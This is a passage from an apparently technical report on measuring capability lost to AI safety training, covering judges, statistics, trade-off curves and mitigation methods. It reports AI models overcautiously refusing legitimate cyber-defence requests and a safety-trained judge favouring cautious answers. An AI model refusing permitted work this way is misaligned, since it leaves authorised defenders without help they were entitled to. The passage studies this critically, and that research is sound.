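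A win rate doesn't show how much better the winning answers were. A rate of 46 percent could come from slightly worse wording in many answers or from serious omissions in a few. The win rate also counts refusals and thin answers alike as losses, so researchers should calculate it again using only the requests that both models answered. Suppose 40 of the 220 losses in the example were refusals. Without them, the model has 180 wins and 100 ties in 460 comparisons, a win rate of 50 percent, so refusals explain the whole deficit.

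Human judges are expensive, so researchers often use another language model as the judge. Such a judge may favour whichever answer comes first, which researchers can counter by running every comparison in both orders. It may also favour longer answers, which is a particular problem here because a safety-trained model may win comparisons just by adding warnings. And it may favour text from its own model family, so the judge should come from a developer whose models are not in the comparison.

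The model acting as judge has usually had safety training too. Cui and colleagues tried Claude 3 Opus as a moderator for OR-Bench and rejected it as too conservative. GPT-4 refused to classify 11 of the most harmful answers in Röttger and colleagues' study. A judge that rewards caution may prefer an answer because it omits the details whose loss the researcher wants to measure. The best protection is to have people who know the subject judge a sample of the same pairs, and to publish how often they agree with the model.

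### Requests from professional work

The tests so far use requests that researchers or models wrote for testing. Requests from people at work give a better idea of how a refusal hinders them. *Defensive Refusal Bias*, a 2026 paper by Campbell, Kale and colleagues at Scale AI, examines how Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B answered 2,390 requests collected from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. In the competition, teams of American students defend live computer systems against professional attackers.

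The models refused 291 times, a rate of 12.2 percent. Claude refused 19.5 percent of the requests, GPT-4o 10.2 percent and Llama 6.6 percent. The refusal rate was highest, at 43.8 percent, for system hardening, which means closing off weaknesses before an attacker finds them. It was 34.3 percent for analysing malicious software and zero for reading logs.

Models refused requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as other requests. They also refused 21.8 percent of requests that mentioned permission, for instance by saying that the user was on the defending team, compared with 11.6 percent of those that didn't. When the researchers rewrote requests to remove the mentions of permission, the rate fell to 13.7 percent. Part of that fall may have come from asking again, because models sometimes answer a repeated request differently. Resubmitting the unchanged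 requests would have shown how much.

In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a summary on the company's website, Campbell (2026) describes the headline figure of 12.2 percent as outright refusals and adds that it rises once vague answers are counted too. But in the paper, the 12.2 percent already includes answers that deflect the question or give only generic guidance.

Campbell and colleagues also counted an answer as a refusal if it contained certain phrases, some of which are common in good security advice, such as "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A helpful answer that told a student to look for potentially malicious programs would therefore count as a refusal. Such wording is most likely in the tasks with the highest refusal rates.

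Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand. The phrase search had flagged 50 percent of them as refusals, but the researchers found only 35 percent. The paper concludes from this that its rates are upper bounds, which doesn't necessarily follow. The paper describes the sample as random, but a random sample should contain about 12 percent flagged answers, not 50. Perhaps the researchers drew equal numbers of flagged and unflagged answers. If so, the reported 80 percent agreement implies that 35 of the 100 flagged answers were not refusals and that 5 of the 100 unflagged ones were.

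Applying those error rates to the whole dataset gives a total of 12.3 percent, almost the same as the published figure, because missed refusals roughly offset false alarms. The rates for individual tasks would change much more. If the errors were equally common in every task, the rate for system hardening would fall from 43.8 to about 31 percent, and the rate for log analysis would rise from zero to 5 percent.

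The paper doesn't give the number of requests for each task either. A rate of 43.8 percent could mean 7 refusals among 16 requests or 70 among 160, and the first would be very weak evidence.

Campbell and colleagues count all refusals as mistakes because the competition was authorised, but some of the requests may not have deserved an answer. One student asked for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network every five seconds. An attacker could ask for the same thing, and the model could not check who was asking. A developer or legislator might knowingly accept some of these refusals.

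The study covers three models from 2024 and doesn't compare them with versions that had no safety training. This matters less here than on a reasoning test, because such versions would probably refuse very little. But it means the study can't show whether safety training made the answers the models did give worse. The researchers also planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, which would have shown whether refusals hurt the defenders, but the paper reports no result.

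More recent evidence is mostly anecdotal. In *The safety penalty*, an opinion piece for Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that the guardrails of leading models are becoming stricter as the models get better at cybersecurity. His main example is from July 2026, when the AI company Hugging Face was investigating a break-in and its usual cloud model refused to help with the forensic work. Switching to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 delayed the company's response to the break-in. Bianco gives no refusal rate, but his example suggests that a better measure for professional work is the time people lose when they have to rephrase a request, change models or do the task by hand.

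### Converting a loss into computing power

Benchmark points, refusal rates and win rates can't be added together to give one figure. Leike proposes expressing a loss in performance as the extra computing power needed to make up for it. If the safety-trained model can match the comparison model's score only by using T percent more computation when it answers, the loss is expressed as T percent.

One way to use the extra computation is best-of-n sampling, in which the model produces n answers and a person or program keeps the best. If the safety-trained model always needs two answers where the comparison model needs one, safety training increases the computation required by 100 percent.

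In Leike's second example the model needs best-of-4 on a tenth of its tasks. He multiplies 4 by 10 percent and gets 40 percent. By his own definition the answer is 30 percent. Out of 100 tasks, 90 need one answer each and 10 need four, which makes 130 answers instead of 100. His figure includes the first answer to each of the ten tasks, which the comparison model would also have to produce. Counted the same way, best-of-2 on every task would come to 200 percent. The general formula is

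extra computation = share of tasks × (n − 1).

The conversion depends on how often repeated attempts succeed. In the earlier invented example, a model scored 72 without safety data and 70 with it, so it has to solve 2 more tasks in every 100 to make up the difference. If a program can identify the failed answers and each new attempt succeeds 70 percent of the time, the model needs about 3 extra attempts per 100 tasks, an increase of 3 percent. But the failed tasks are probably the hard ones. If a new attempt at those succeeds only 20 percent of the time, the model needs 10 extra attempts, an increase of 10 percent.

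Some losses in capability cannot be sensibly converted into extra computation. If a model refuses a request every time, no amount of computation spent on further attempts will produce an answer. On open questions, no program can identify the best answer, so the expense of choosing among the attempts must also be counted.

Anyone reporting the percentage also needs to say what it is a percentage of. Leike imagines using AI systems for alignment research that would take 1 percent of the development cost of a new system. If aligned systems needed 1,000 percent more computation for that research, it would take 11 percent of the development cost. A developer might accept that, but a 1,000 percent increase in the computation for every customer's request would ruin the business.

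### Converting a loss into months of progress

A loss can also be expressed as time, by asking how long the field takes to gain as much capability as the safety measure removed. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By its estimates, the best score on the index has risen by 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. Then

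months of progress = 12 × loss in index points ÷ points gained per year.

One index point therefore corresponds to about 0.8 months, so a model that lost 2 points would be about 1.6 months behind.

The result is easy to understand but also easy to misuse. The conversion applies only to points on the index, so a researcher can't treat a 2-point loss on MMLU as six or seven weeks of progress. The researcher has to test both models on enough benchmarks to place each of them on the index. The conversion also uses the rate at which the world's best models improve. A small developer whose models improve by 7 points a year would need more than three months to make up a 2-point loss on the index.

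The figure also depends on the pace of progress at the frontier, so it can change even if the model doesn't. If that pace doubled, the same loss would equal half as many months, although users would be missing just as much capability. Because the index summarises general capability, a model that lost a lot in one skill and little elsewhere might seem only a few weeks behind. Over-refusal might not affect the index at all, so a model could match its comparison model's score and still be of little use to someone defending a network.

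## Relating the cost to the safety gained, and ruling out chance

A capability loss, measured in any unit, is hard to judge without knowing how much safer the model became and whether the loss could be due to chance. *Safety Tax*, which Huang, Hu and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology published in March 2025, is a good study to practise on because it reports both the capability loss and the safety gain, and its tables are short enough to check by hand.

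### The experiment

Huang and colleagues used three reasoning models with about 32 billion parameters: s1.1-32B, a DeepSeek model that they call DeepSeek32B, and LIMO. Different teams had made them by training the same Qwen model to reason. That training improved the model's science and mathematics but also made it answer more harmful requests.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model separately on two datasets, making five passes through 1,000 safety examples from each. In DirectRefusal, every harmful request comes with the same short thought ("I should not answer this question!") and a refusal. The examples from SafeChain, an existing dataset, contain long reasoning about the request, followed by a refusal.

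To measure harm, the researchers put 1,000 harmful questions from the BeaverTails collection to each model, and a moderation model judged the answers. These are the results for s1.1:

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA (%) | MATH-500 (%) | Average (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| s1.1, before safety training | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4 |
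| s1.1 after DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8 |
| s1.1 after SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it made s1.1 worse at reasoning than the Qwen model it came from. SafeChain reduced s1.1's reasoning ability much less, but it removed only about half of the harmful answers.

### Cost per point of safety

The obvious way to relate the two is to divide one by the other:

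cost per point of safety = accuracy points lost ÷ percentage points of harmful answers removed.

With DirectRefusal, s1.1 lost 30.91 points of average accuracy and gave 59.6 points fewer harmful answers, so each point of safety cost about 0.52 points of accuracy. With SafeChain the figure is 7.09 ÷ 29.6, or about 0.24. (The paper's text gives the SafeChain safety gain as 29.1 points, but its table implies 29.6.)

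For the other two models, Huang and colleagues report only GPQA. The scores fit a test of 198 questions, so they convert into whole numbers of correct answers:

| Model | GPQA (%) | Correct answers out of 198 | Harmful answers (%) | GPQA points lost per point of harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1, before safety training | 58.59 | 116 | 60.4 | |
| s1.1 after DirectRefusal | 35.35 | 70 | 0.8 | 0.39 |
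| s1.1 after SafeChain | 51.52 | 102 | 30.8 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek32B, before safety training | 55.56 | 110 | 50.7 | |
| DeepSeek32B after DirectRefusal | 40.40 | 80 | 6.3 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek32B after SafeChain | 54.55 | 108 | 42.1 | 0.12 |
| LIMO, before safety training | 49.49 | 98 | 29.5 | |
| LIMO after DirectRefusal | 34.85 | 69 | 1.2 | 0.52 |
| LIMO after SafeChain | 41.41 | 82 | 30.5 | no safety gain |

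LIMO with SafeChain lost 8.08 points on GPQA while its harmful answers rose by 1.0 point, so it lost capability without becoming safer. Dividing the capability loss by the safety gain gives about −8, which is useless because a model that became both safer and more capable would also get a negative ratio. Anyone who publishes the ratio should therefore publish the capability loss and the safety gain next to it.

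The ratio also depends on which safety test is used. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, a 2026 paper by Xie, Huang and colleagues, trained a smaller model, s1.1-7B, on a safety dataset called R1-ACT. Average reasoning accuracy fell by 36.7 points. On three tests of refusal, the average share of safe answers rose by 60.1 points, so the model lost 0.61 points of accuracy for each point of safety gained. On BeaverTails, harmful answers fell by only 15.1 points, so the ratio was 2.4, about four times as high for the same model.

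The capability lost per point of safety also varies. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on ten DirectRefusal examples, which cut harmful answers on BeaverTails from 55.1 percent to 5.7 percent, and a thousand examples cut them to 1.2 percent. Ten examples gave nearly all the improvement, so an average over the thousand is a poor guide to how much capability was lost for the last few points. But even after ten examples, the model stopped answering about 48 percent of the harmless requests in XSTest, all of which it had answered before.

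### Could the loss be chance?

A benchmark contains a limited number of questions, and a different selection would have given a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool. The standard error then measures how far a score typically strays from the score on the whole pool. For a share p of correct answers on n questions it is

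standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n).

The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). Researchers usually take a difference seriously if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because chance alone produces one that large only 5 percent of the time.

On GPQA, each s1.1 score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 5 points. After DirectRefusal, the score fell by 46 questions, or 23.2 points, which is 4.8 standard errors. After SafeChain, it fell by 14 questions, or 7.1 points, which is 1.4 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap of at least 7.1 points about one time in six.

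The other two models show the same pattern. DirectRefusal lowered their GPQA scores by about 3 standard errors each, while SafeChain lowered DeepSeek32B's by 0.2 and LIMO's by 1.6. After SafeChain training, LIMO gave 10 more harmful answers in 1,000, a difference of half a standard error. SafeChain therefore had no detectable safety benefit for LIMO, and LIMO's loss on GPQA may also have been due to chance.

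AIME has far too few questions to rule out chance. s1.1's score fell 10 points after SafeChain, but that is a difference of only three questions, and the standard error is about 12 points.

When a measured loss could be due to chance, safety training may still have reduced capability. DeepSeek32B scored 1.0 point lower with SafeChain, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a gain of 8.8 points to a loss of 10.8. A developer who wants to claim that safety training doesn't reduce capability has to choose a margin beforehand, say 2 points, and show that the whole interval lies inside it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of equivalence test. It also compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero, to check for false alarms.

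If researchers follow *SAVeR$^2$* and count every capability gain as zero, noise can make a safety measure appear to reduce capability when it doesn't. On GPQA, with a standard error of 5 points, a measure with no effect would show an average tax of about 2 points.

### Comparing answers question by question

The calculation so far treats the two scores as independent, but both models answered the same questions. If the models tend to get the same questions wrong, much of the luck in which questions were chosen affects both scores equally and cancels out when they are compared. A paired test takes this into account by comparing the models question by question. It requires no extra data, and Miller recommends it wherever researchers have both models' results on each question.

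Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, work out a paired test for models that a developer has compressed or otherwise changed to run more cheaply. The same test suits safety training. Let b be the number of questions that only the original model answers correctly and c the number that only the changed model does. Questions that both get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which model is better. If the change did no harm, each of the b + c remaining questions is as likely to favour one model as the other, like the toss of a coin. The researcher calculates how often a fair coin would give b or more heads in b + c tosses. As a rough guide, the difference in standard errors is

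(b − c) ÷ √(b + c).

For s1.1 with SafeChain, b − c is 14, but b + c can't be worked out from the published totals. If s1.1 lost 17 questions and gained 3, chance alone would produce a net loss at least that large about once in 800 trials, so the loss is almost certainly real. If it lost 47 and gained 33, the probability is about 7 percent. The fall exceeds two standard errors if fewer than 49 of the 198 answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Huang and colleagues could settle this quickly from the model's answers to individual questions, so a regulator has good reason to ask for those answers as well as totals.

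Rounding inside the computer can change a model's answers even when the settings allow no randomness. This changed 1.3 percent of the marks when Kübler and colleagues ran the same Llama 3.1 8B model twice with the same command, and up to 2.8 percent on other hardware or software. With about 20,000 questions, however, their test still detected a fall of 0.3 points in a 70-billion-parameter model's score.

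The test detects a loss but doesn't identify its cause. One compressed version of that 70-billion-parameter model scored 39 points lower, and Kübler and colleagues attribute most of the drop to a probable bug in the software that ran it. A safety study could wrongly attribute a loss from such a bug to safety training.

### Repeated answers and repeated training

Reasoning models usually generate text partly at random, so the same model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces this noise. In Miller's example with 198 questions, the same number as in GPQA, the smallest difference that a study would detect 80 percent of the time is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. On those assumptions, even ten answers per question would not have been quite enough to reliably detect the 7.1-point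 capability loss from SafeChain.

By the same formula, a study would need about 8,700 questions with one answer each, or about 2,800 with ten answers each, to detect a loss of 2 points. Miller's example assumes a wide spread of difficulty and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models on each question. Two versions of one model would often agree more closely than that, so fewer questions would be enough. Even so, a published loss of 2 points on GPQA alone is almost no evidence of a real loss.

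The standard error should also account for groups of related questions, such as several about one passage of text, because they are not independent evidence. Miller found that this adjustment could make the standard error three times as large.

None of these standard errors includes the luck of the training run, which researchers can measure only by training again, as Lambert and colleagues did for Tülu 3. Xie and colleagues repeated the training of s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal, although they did so to test their own method and Huang worked on both papers:

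| Result for s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | Huang and colleagues, 2025 | Xie and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, before and after (%) | 40.0, 13.3 | 26.7, 20.0 |
| GPQA, before and after (%) | 58.6, 35.4 | 60.1, 35.4 |
| MATH-500, before and after (%) | 91.6, 48.8 | 92.6, 74.4 |
| Harmful answers, before and after (%) | 60.4, 0.8 | 59.5, 0.5 |
| Average accuracy lost per point of harm removed | 0.52 | 0.28 |

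The two studies found almost the same safety gain and the same loss on GPQA, but the second found a loss of 18.2 points on MATH-500 instead of 42.8. Both used the same 500 questions, so the selection of questions can't explain the gap between their scores after training. It may be due to differences in marking, in the permitted length of answers, or in how the training runs turned out. The AIME scores differed by four questions even before any safety training. Overall, the capability lost per point of safety gained was little more than half what the first study found, for the same model and the same safety data. A lawmaker relying on the first paper's figure of 0.52 could not have known from that paper that the result might vary this much.

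### Several benchmarks at once

Huang and colleagues average three benchmarks with equal weight, which gives the 30 questions of AIME as much influence as the 500 of MATH-500. AIME accounts for over 80 percent of the statistical noise in the average. Assuming again that the scores are independent, the average loss of 7.09 points with SafeChain is only 1.6 standard errors. Weighting every question equally in the same results gives a loss of 5.2 points, or 2.7 standard errors, because s1.1 answered 38 fewer of the 728 questions correctly.

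Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to combine benchmarks. The first pools all the questions, as in the last calculation, and works best when a loss is spread over many tasks. The second takes the benchmark with the clearest fall and calculates how often chance would produce a fall that clear on at least one benchmark in the set. It suits a loss confined to one skill. The third, Fisher's method, combines the probabilities from the separate benchmarks. For s1.1 with SafeChain, it gives a combined probability of about 1 percent. SafeChain therefore probably did reduce this model's reasoning ability, even though GPQA alone can't show it, but the size of the loss remains very uncertain. Using the equally weighted average, the 95 percent interval for capability lost per point of safety gained runs from about −0.06 to 0.53, which includes DirectRefusal's 0.52.

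Testing many results separately makes a false positive more likely. If safety training has no real effect on any of twenty benchmarks, a researcher should still expect about one to show a significant difference at the 5 percent level. The same problem arises in studies that compare many models or many versions of a safety measure. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired method to any number of models and tries it on six models and 1,497 shared questions. Claims about which model ranked higher held up only after the analysis accounted for both the shared questions and the number of comparisons.

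The calculations are routine, and free software does them. Kübler and colleagues supply a script for a widely used testing program, and the Python library *evalci* (2026) handles pairing, grouped questions and corrections for multiple comparisons. According to its documentation, researchers have mostly reported benchmark results without error bars. The tables in *Safety Tax*, for example, have none.

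### A conflicting result for SafeChain

*SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning two smaller DeepSeek models, R1-7B and R1-8B, on its dataset improved safety while preserving performance on six tests of mathematics and coding. Huang and colleagues say that their own result contradicts this.

The two papers disagree partly because they describe similar losses differently. On MATH-500, R1-8B fell 3.4 points, from 86.6 to 83.2 percent, and Jiang and colleagues describe performance as preserved. Huang and colleagues found that s1.1 fell 4.2 points on the same test, and they call the overall loss significant. Neither paper gives a standard error.

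R1-8B's score on AIME rose from 5 correct answers to 13, a gain of about 2.4 standard errors. But this was one of twelve comparisons, across six benchmarks and two models, and the probability of at least one gap this large by chance alone is about one in five. R1-7B's gain on the coding test HumanEval, from 39.0 to 63.4 percent, is too large to attribute to chance. But training on short safe answers from GPT-3.5 raised that score almost as much while cutting the model's score on a harder coding test from 39.3 to 14.5 percent. The HumanEval gain may therefore come more from how the model presents its code than from better reasoning.

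The experiments also differed in ways that matter:

| | Jiang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Two DeepSeek models, 7 and 8 billion parameters | Three models, about 32 billion parameters |
| SafeChain examples | 40,000, of which 55% were harmless requests | 1,000, all plain harmful requests |
| Passes through the data | 2 | 5 |
| Learning rate (size of each adjustment) | 0.00001 | 0.00005 |

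The amount of training can't explain the larger loss, because Jiang and colleagues' models went through sixteen times as many examples. The larger adjustments and the absence of harmless requests are more likely reasons. The match between data and model may also matter. A DeepSeek model wrote SafeChain's answers, and DeepSeek32B lost only two GPQA questions after training on it. Huang and colleagues suggest that data resembling a model's own output does less damage, although DeepSeek32B's harmful answers also fell by just 8.6 points. *Beyond SFT* (2025), which tested SafeChain and two other safety datasets, likewise concludes that such fine-tuning can harm reasoning, depending on the quality and consistency of the data. The two teams' figures for the capability lost to SafeChain can therefore differ without either being wrong.

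### The trade-off curve

With SafeChain, s1.1 lost less than half as much capability per point of safety gained as it did with DirectRefusal. But it still gave harmful answers to 30.8 percent of harmful questions, so the lower ratio doesn't make SafeChain the better method. A developer who has to get below 5 percent can't use SafeChain in that form.

Safety training methods are best compared with a trade-off curve, which shows the smallest loss of capability at which each level of safety can be reached. A researcher trains several versions of the model with each method, from gentle to severe, by changing the number of examples or passes, and plots each version's safety against its capability. The researcher then drops any version if another is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The remaining points show the best trade-off found so far. A new method can improve on it, so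 the measured curve is only an upper limit on the smallest possible loss.

Comparing two methods is fair only when they reach the same level of safety. For s1.1, that would mean weakening DirectRefusal until about 31 percent of answers were harmful and then comparing its reasoning scores with SafeChain's. Huang and colleagues report each method at only one strength, so their results can't show which would have the higher reasoning scores at equal safety.

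Xie and colleagues' experiments with R1-ACT come close to an ideal comparison. They trained s1.1-7B once on the original examples and once on versions that the model had reworded itself. Both trained models gave 98.4 percent safe answers on the three refusal tests, and on BeaverTails they gave 40.0 and 39.9 percent harmful answers. Average reasoning accuracy was 21.1 percent with the original examples and 42.3 percent with the reworded ones. At equal safety, at least 21 of the 36.7 points lost with the original data were avoidable. (Other methods that lower the cost come up in the next section.)

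Their DirectRefusal results show why the safety levels must match closely. Rewording preserved far more reasoning ability there too, but safe answers on WildJailbreak, a test of disguised harmful requests, fell from 98.8 to 91.2 percent. Some of the gain in reasoning may have come from accepting a less safe model, and nobody can tell how much without testing intermediate versions. For a legal rule, the relevant figure is the capability lost at the level of safety the rule requires.

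### A geometric version of the curve

Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, tries to derive the shape of this curve from how a model represents information. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of d numbers, which can be pictured as a point in d-dimensional space. Young assumes that moving the point in one direction makes the model's behaviour safer and moving it in another makes the model more capable at some task. Safety training moves the point a limited distance B, because developers penalise changes that take the model too far from where it started.

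Let α be the angle between the two directions, and let ΔC be the part of the shift that lies along the capability direction. By Pythagoras, the shift can have at most a length of √(B² − ΔC²) at right angles to that direction. The safety direction has a share cos α along the capability direction and a share sin α at right angles to it. The largest possible safety gain ΔS is therefore

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²).

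This is the trade-off curve, and it forms part of an ellipse. Young also defines a tax rate, which for a single capability is

τ = cos² α.

If a developer insists on no change in capability (ΔC = 0), the largest safety gain is B sin α, or B√(1 − τ). If the developer wants as much safety as possible, the shift goes straight along the safety direction, and capability changes by B cos α. Trying several angles shows what the rate does and doesn't capture:

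| Angle α | Tax rate τ | Safety gain with capability unchanged | Change in capability at maximum safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | +B |
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.87B | +0.5B |
| 90° | 0 | B | 0 |
| 120° | 0.25 | 0.87B | −0.5B |
| 180° | 1 | 0 | −B |

Because the tax rate squares the cosine of the angle, it is the same at 60 and 120 degrees, even though at maximum safety the model gains capability at 60 degrees and loses it at 120. By Young's own formula, safety and capability rise together at zero degrees, and the hard case is at 180. Young instead describes an angle near zero as the hard case, where any gain in safety brings a nearly equal loss of capability. Anyone using the rate to measure capability loss would also have to report the sign of the cosine.

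With the sign restored, the curve shows why a single ratio misleads. At 120 degrees, the first 87 percent of the possible safety gain can be achieved without losing capability. Going from 87 to 95 percent reduces capability by about 0.2B, and the last 5 percent reduces it by another 0.3B. A strict rule could therefore sacrifice much more capability than a slightly weaker one.

Young goes on to ask how the tax rate changes with the size of the model. Some capabilities may overlap with safety because of what they involve. Knowing chemistry includes knowing how to make dangerous compounds, for example. Others have nothing to do with safety, but a model has to fit more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap slightly by accident. A direction chosen at random in d dimensions has an average squared overlap of 1/d with any other. With m′ unrelated capabilities, the rate is roughly

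τ ≈ τ₀ + m′/d,

where τ₀ is the part due to real overlap. For 200 unrelated capabilities, the accidental part is about 0.05 in a model with 4,096 dimensions and 0.01 in one with 16,384. The first part, τ₀, stays the same however large the model becomes. Young expects arithmetic and translation to get cheaper to protect as models grow, and persuasive writing and chemistry not to. If the number of unrelated capabilities grows as fast as d, the accidental part doesn't shrink either.

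Young reports no experiment, and notes that several earlier findings fit the theory but doesn't count them as evidence, since other theories would fit them too. The derivation assumes that safety and capability correspond to straight directions and that training moves the model only a short way. It also describes average behaviour, not resistance to determined attacks. Heavy fine-tuning that halves a score on MATH-500 may well fall outside those limits. The theory gives only the best possible result, and the R1-ACT experiment shows that an ordinary training recipe can fall far short of it.

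Researchers could test this fairly simply by estimating the directions before safety training, predicting which tasks will decline most, and then training the model and checking whether the tasks decline in the predicted order. Repeating the test on models of different sizes would show whether part of the capability loss shrinks as models get larger. Until someone does this, a regulator has no good reason to assume from this theory that larger models will lose less capability to safety training.

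## What studies of safety training have found

Some models have lost most of their reasoning ability through safety training, while others have shown no measurable loss. Much of the difference comes from the training method and the data. Several recent methods make models refuse about as reliably as plain fine-tuning does while preserving far more capability. But the researchers who report these small losses have usually tested methods they invented, and seldom on models near the frontier.

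### Preference training in 2022 and 2023

The earliest results are history now, because today's models are far more capable, but developers still use the remedies that came out of them. When Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on human preferences, it became worse at answering questions about a passage (the tests SQuAD and DROP) and at translating French into English. They repaired much of the damage by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the run. The model then learned to maximise

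reward − β × (drift from the starting model) + γ × (fit to pretraining text),

where the reward model supplies the reward and the developer chooses the weights β and γ. Raising β also keeps a model close to its starting point, but it lowered the reward and never fully restored the scores on SQuAD and DROP. Adding pretraining text worked better, although InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on both tests and on translation.

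In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic trained seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, to be both helpful and harmless. The small models' average accuracy across seven tests fell. The average for the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters rose when the prompt contained no examples and stayed level when it did. The threshold for avoiding a loss, roughly 10 billion parameters, does not carry over to current models, because Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave safety training to a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and measured no average loss.

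OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives average scores on multiple-choice exam questions of 73.7 percent for the pretrained GPT-4 and 74.0 percent for the finished model. On part of MMLU, though, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points, a loss that exam averages don't measure. Comparing the finished model with the raw pretrained one can also hide a loss from refusal training.

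Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, followed an open model with 3 billion parameters through preference training and plotted its reward against its test scores. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation got worse. The best remedy they found was to average the model's parameters from before and after the training:

averaged value = (1 − α) × value before + α × value after.

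A developer can get a trade-off curve from one training run by varying α between 0 and 1. Lin and colleagues then improved the curve by using different values of α for different layers.

Averaging also reduces the losses from safety examples, but it gives up some of the safety. Sun, Zhang and colleagues tried it on Llama 3.1 8B. After supervised fine-tuning, the averaged model kept 51 percent of the improvement on StrongReject and 33 percent of the loss on IFEval. After direct preference optimization (DPO), it kept 40 percent of the improvement and 15 percent of the loss. Averaging therefore suits a developer who can accept a less safe model, but is little use to one who must meet a high fixed safety standard.

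### Rewording the safety examples

Since 2025, much of the research has dealt with reasoning models, which lost a great deal of accuracy in the *Safety Tax* experiments. One possible reason is that another model usually writes the safety examples, and training on them pulls the model being trained away from its own way of reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* proposes having that model restate the reasoning in each example in its own words, then do the same with the final answer. A filter rejects any rewording that runs past 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments) or that comments on the instruction instead of following it. The developer keeps the original text wherever a rewording is rejected, then fine-tunes the model on the resulting examples in the ordinary way.

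Xie and colleagues tried this with three datasets on s1.1-7B, which averaged 57.8 percent on four reasoning tests before safety training:

| Safety dataset | Accuracy lost, original examples (points) | Accuracy lost, reworded examples (points) | Harmful answers, original examples (%) | Harmful answers, reworded examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 39.3 | 9.1 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| STAR-1 | 17.1 | 13.7 | 17.1 | 4.8 |
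| R1-ACT | 36.7 | 15.5 | 40.0 | 39.9 |

Rewording avoided most of the loss with DirectRefusal but very little of it with STAR-1, a set of 1,000 filtered examples of reasoning about safety policies. On the larger s1.1-32B, rewording cut the DirectRefusal loss from 21.4 points to 8.3, but the model also gave fewer safe answers on WildJailbreak, 82.0 percent instead of 91.6.

To test their explanation, Xie and colleagues fine-tuned s1.1-7B on 600 DirectRefusal examples and varied the share that the model had reworded. As that share rose from none to all, accuracy rose from 29.0 to 66.4 percent, and the model's answers to mathematics problems stayed closer to those it had given before safety training. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because every original DirectRefusal example contains the same short thought, so rewording also makes the examples more varied. Training on examples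 reworded by a different model would have shown whether variety alone was enough. In a companion experiment, 600 original examples apparently left the model at 16.4 percent instead of 29.0, so a single training run may not give a reliable estimate of the size of the effect.

The marking may also exaggerate the losses. In this study, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, from which s1.1-7B derives, scored 19.2 percent on MATH-500, while Alibaba reported about 75 percent for it on the larger test from which MATH-500 is drawn. A marking procedure that misses so many correct answers may count a change in format as a loss of reasoning.

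The most favourable result came from a variant of LoRA, the lighter form of fine-tuning. With the reworded examples, safe answers on the refusal tests rose from 38.3 to 98.7 percent, and reasoning accuracy rose by 1.4 points. But the comparison was extremely weak, because the same training on the original examples left all three refusal scores unchanged and so evidently taught the model nothing about refusing.

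### Correcting each training step

A developer can also keep the same training examples and change how the model learns from them. In each training step, the computer calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that determines how much to change each parameter. A step that makes the model safer may also damage its other abilities. Sun, Zhang and colleagues propose orthogonal gradient projection, which is meant to remove the part of the gradient that causes this damage.

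The developer takes about 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 that test truthfulness. For each set, the computer works out the direction in parameter space that matters most for performance on it. It adjusts the two directions so that they are perpendicular and have length 1, which gives u₁ and u₂. If g is the gradient from the safety examples, the model instead uses

g′ = g − (g · u₁)u₁ − (g · u₂)u₂.

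The dots denote dot products, which measure how far g points along each direction. With only two parameters and one protected direction, (1, 0), a safety gradient of (3, 4) would become (0, 4). The computer recalculates the directions every 5 steps in DPO and every 30 in supervised fine-tuning, because they shift as the model changes. The correction is exact only for very small steps, so it reduces the damage but may not eliminate it.

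These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with the general average taken over six tests, including MMLU and IFEval:

| Version | StrongReject | IFEval | General average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 56.6 | 67.3 | 49.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 97.3 | 57.1 | 47.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning with projection | 94.8 | 60.3 | 48.7 |
| DPO | 97.7 | 41.2 | 40.4 |
| DPO with projection | 85.9 | 63.8 | 49.2 |

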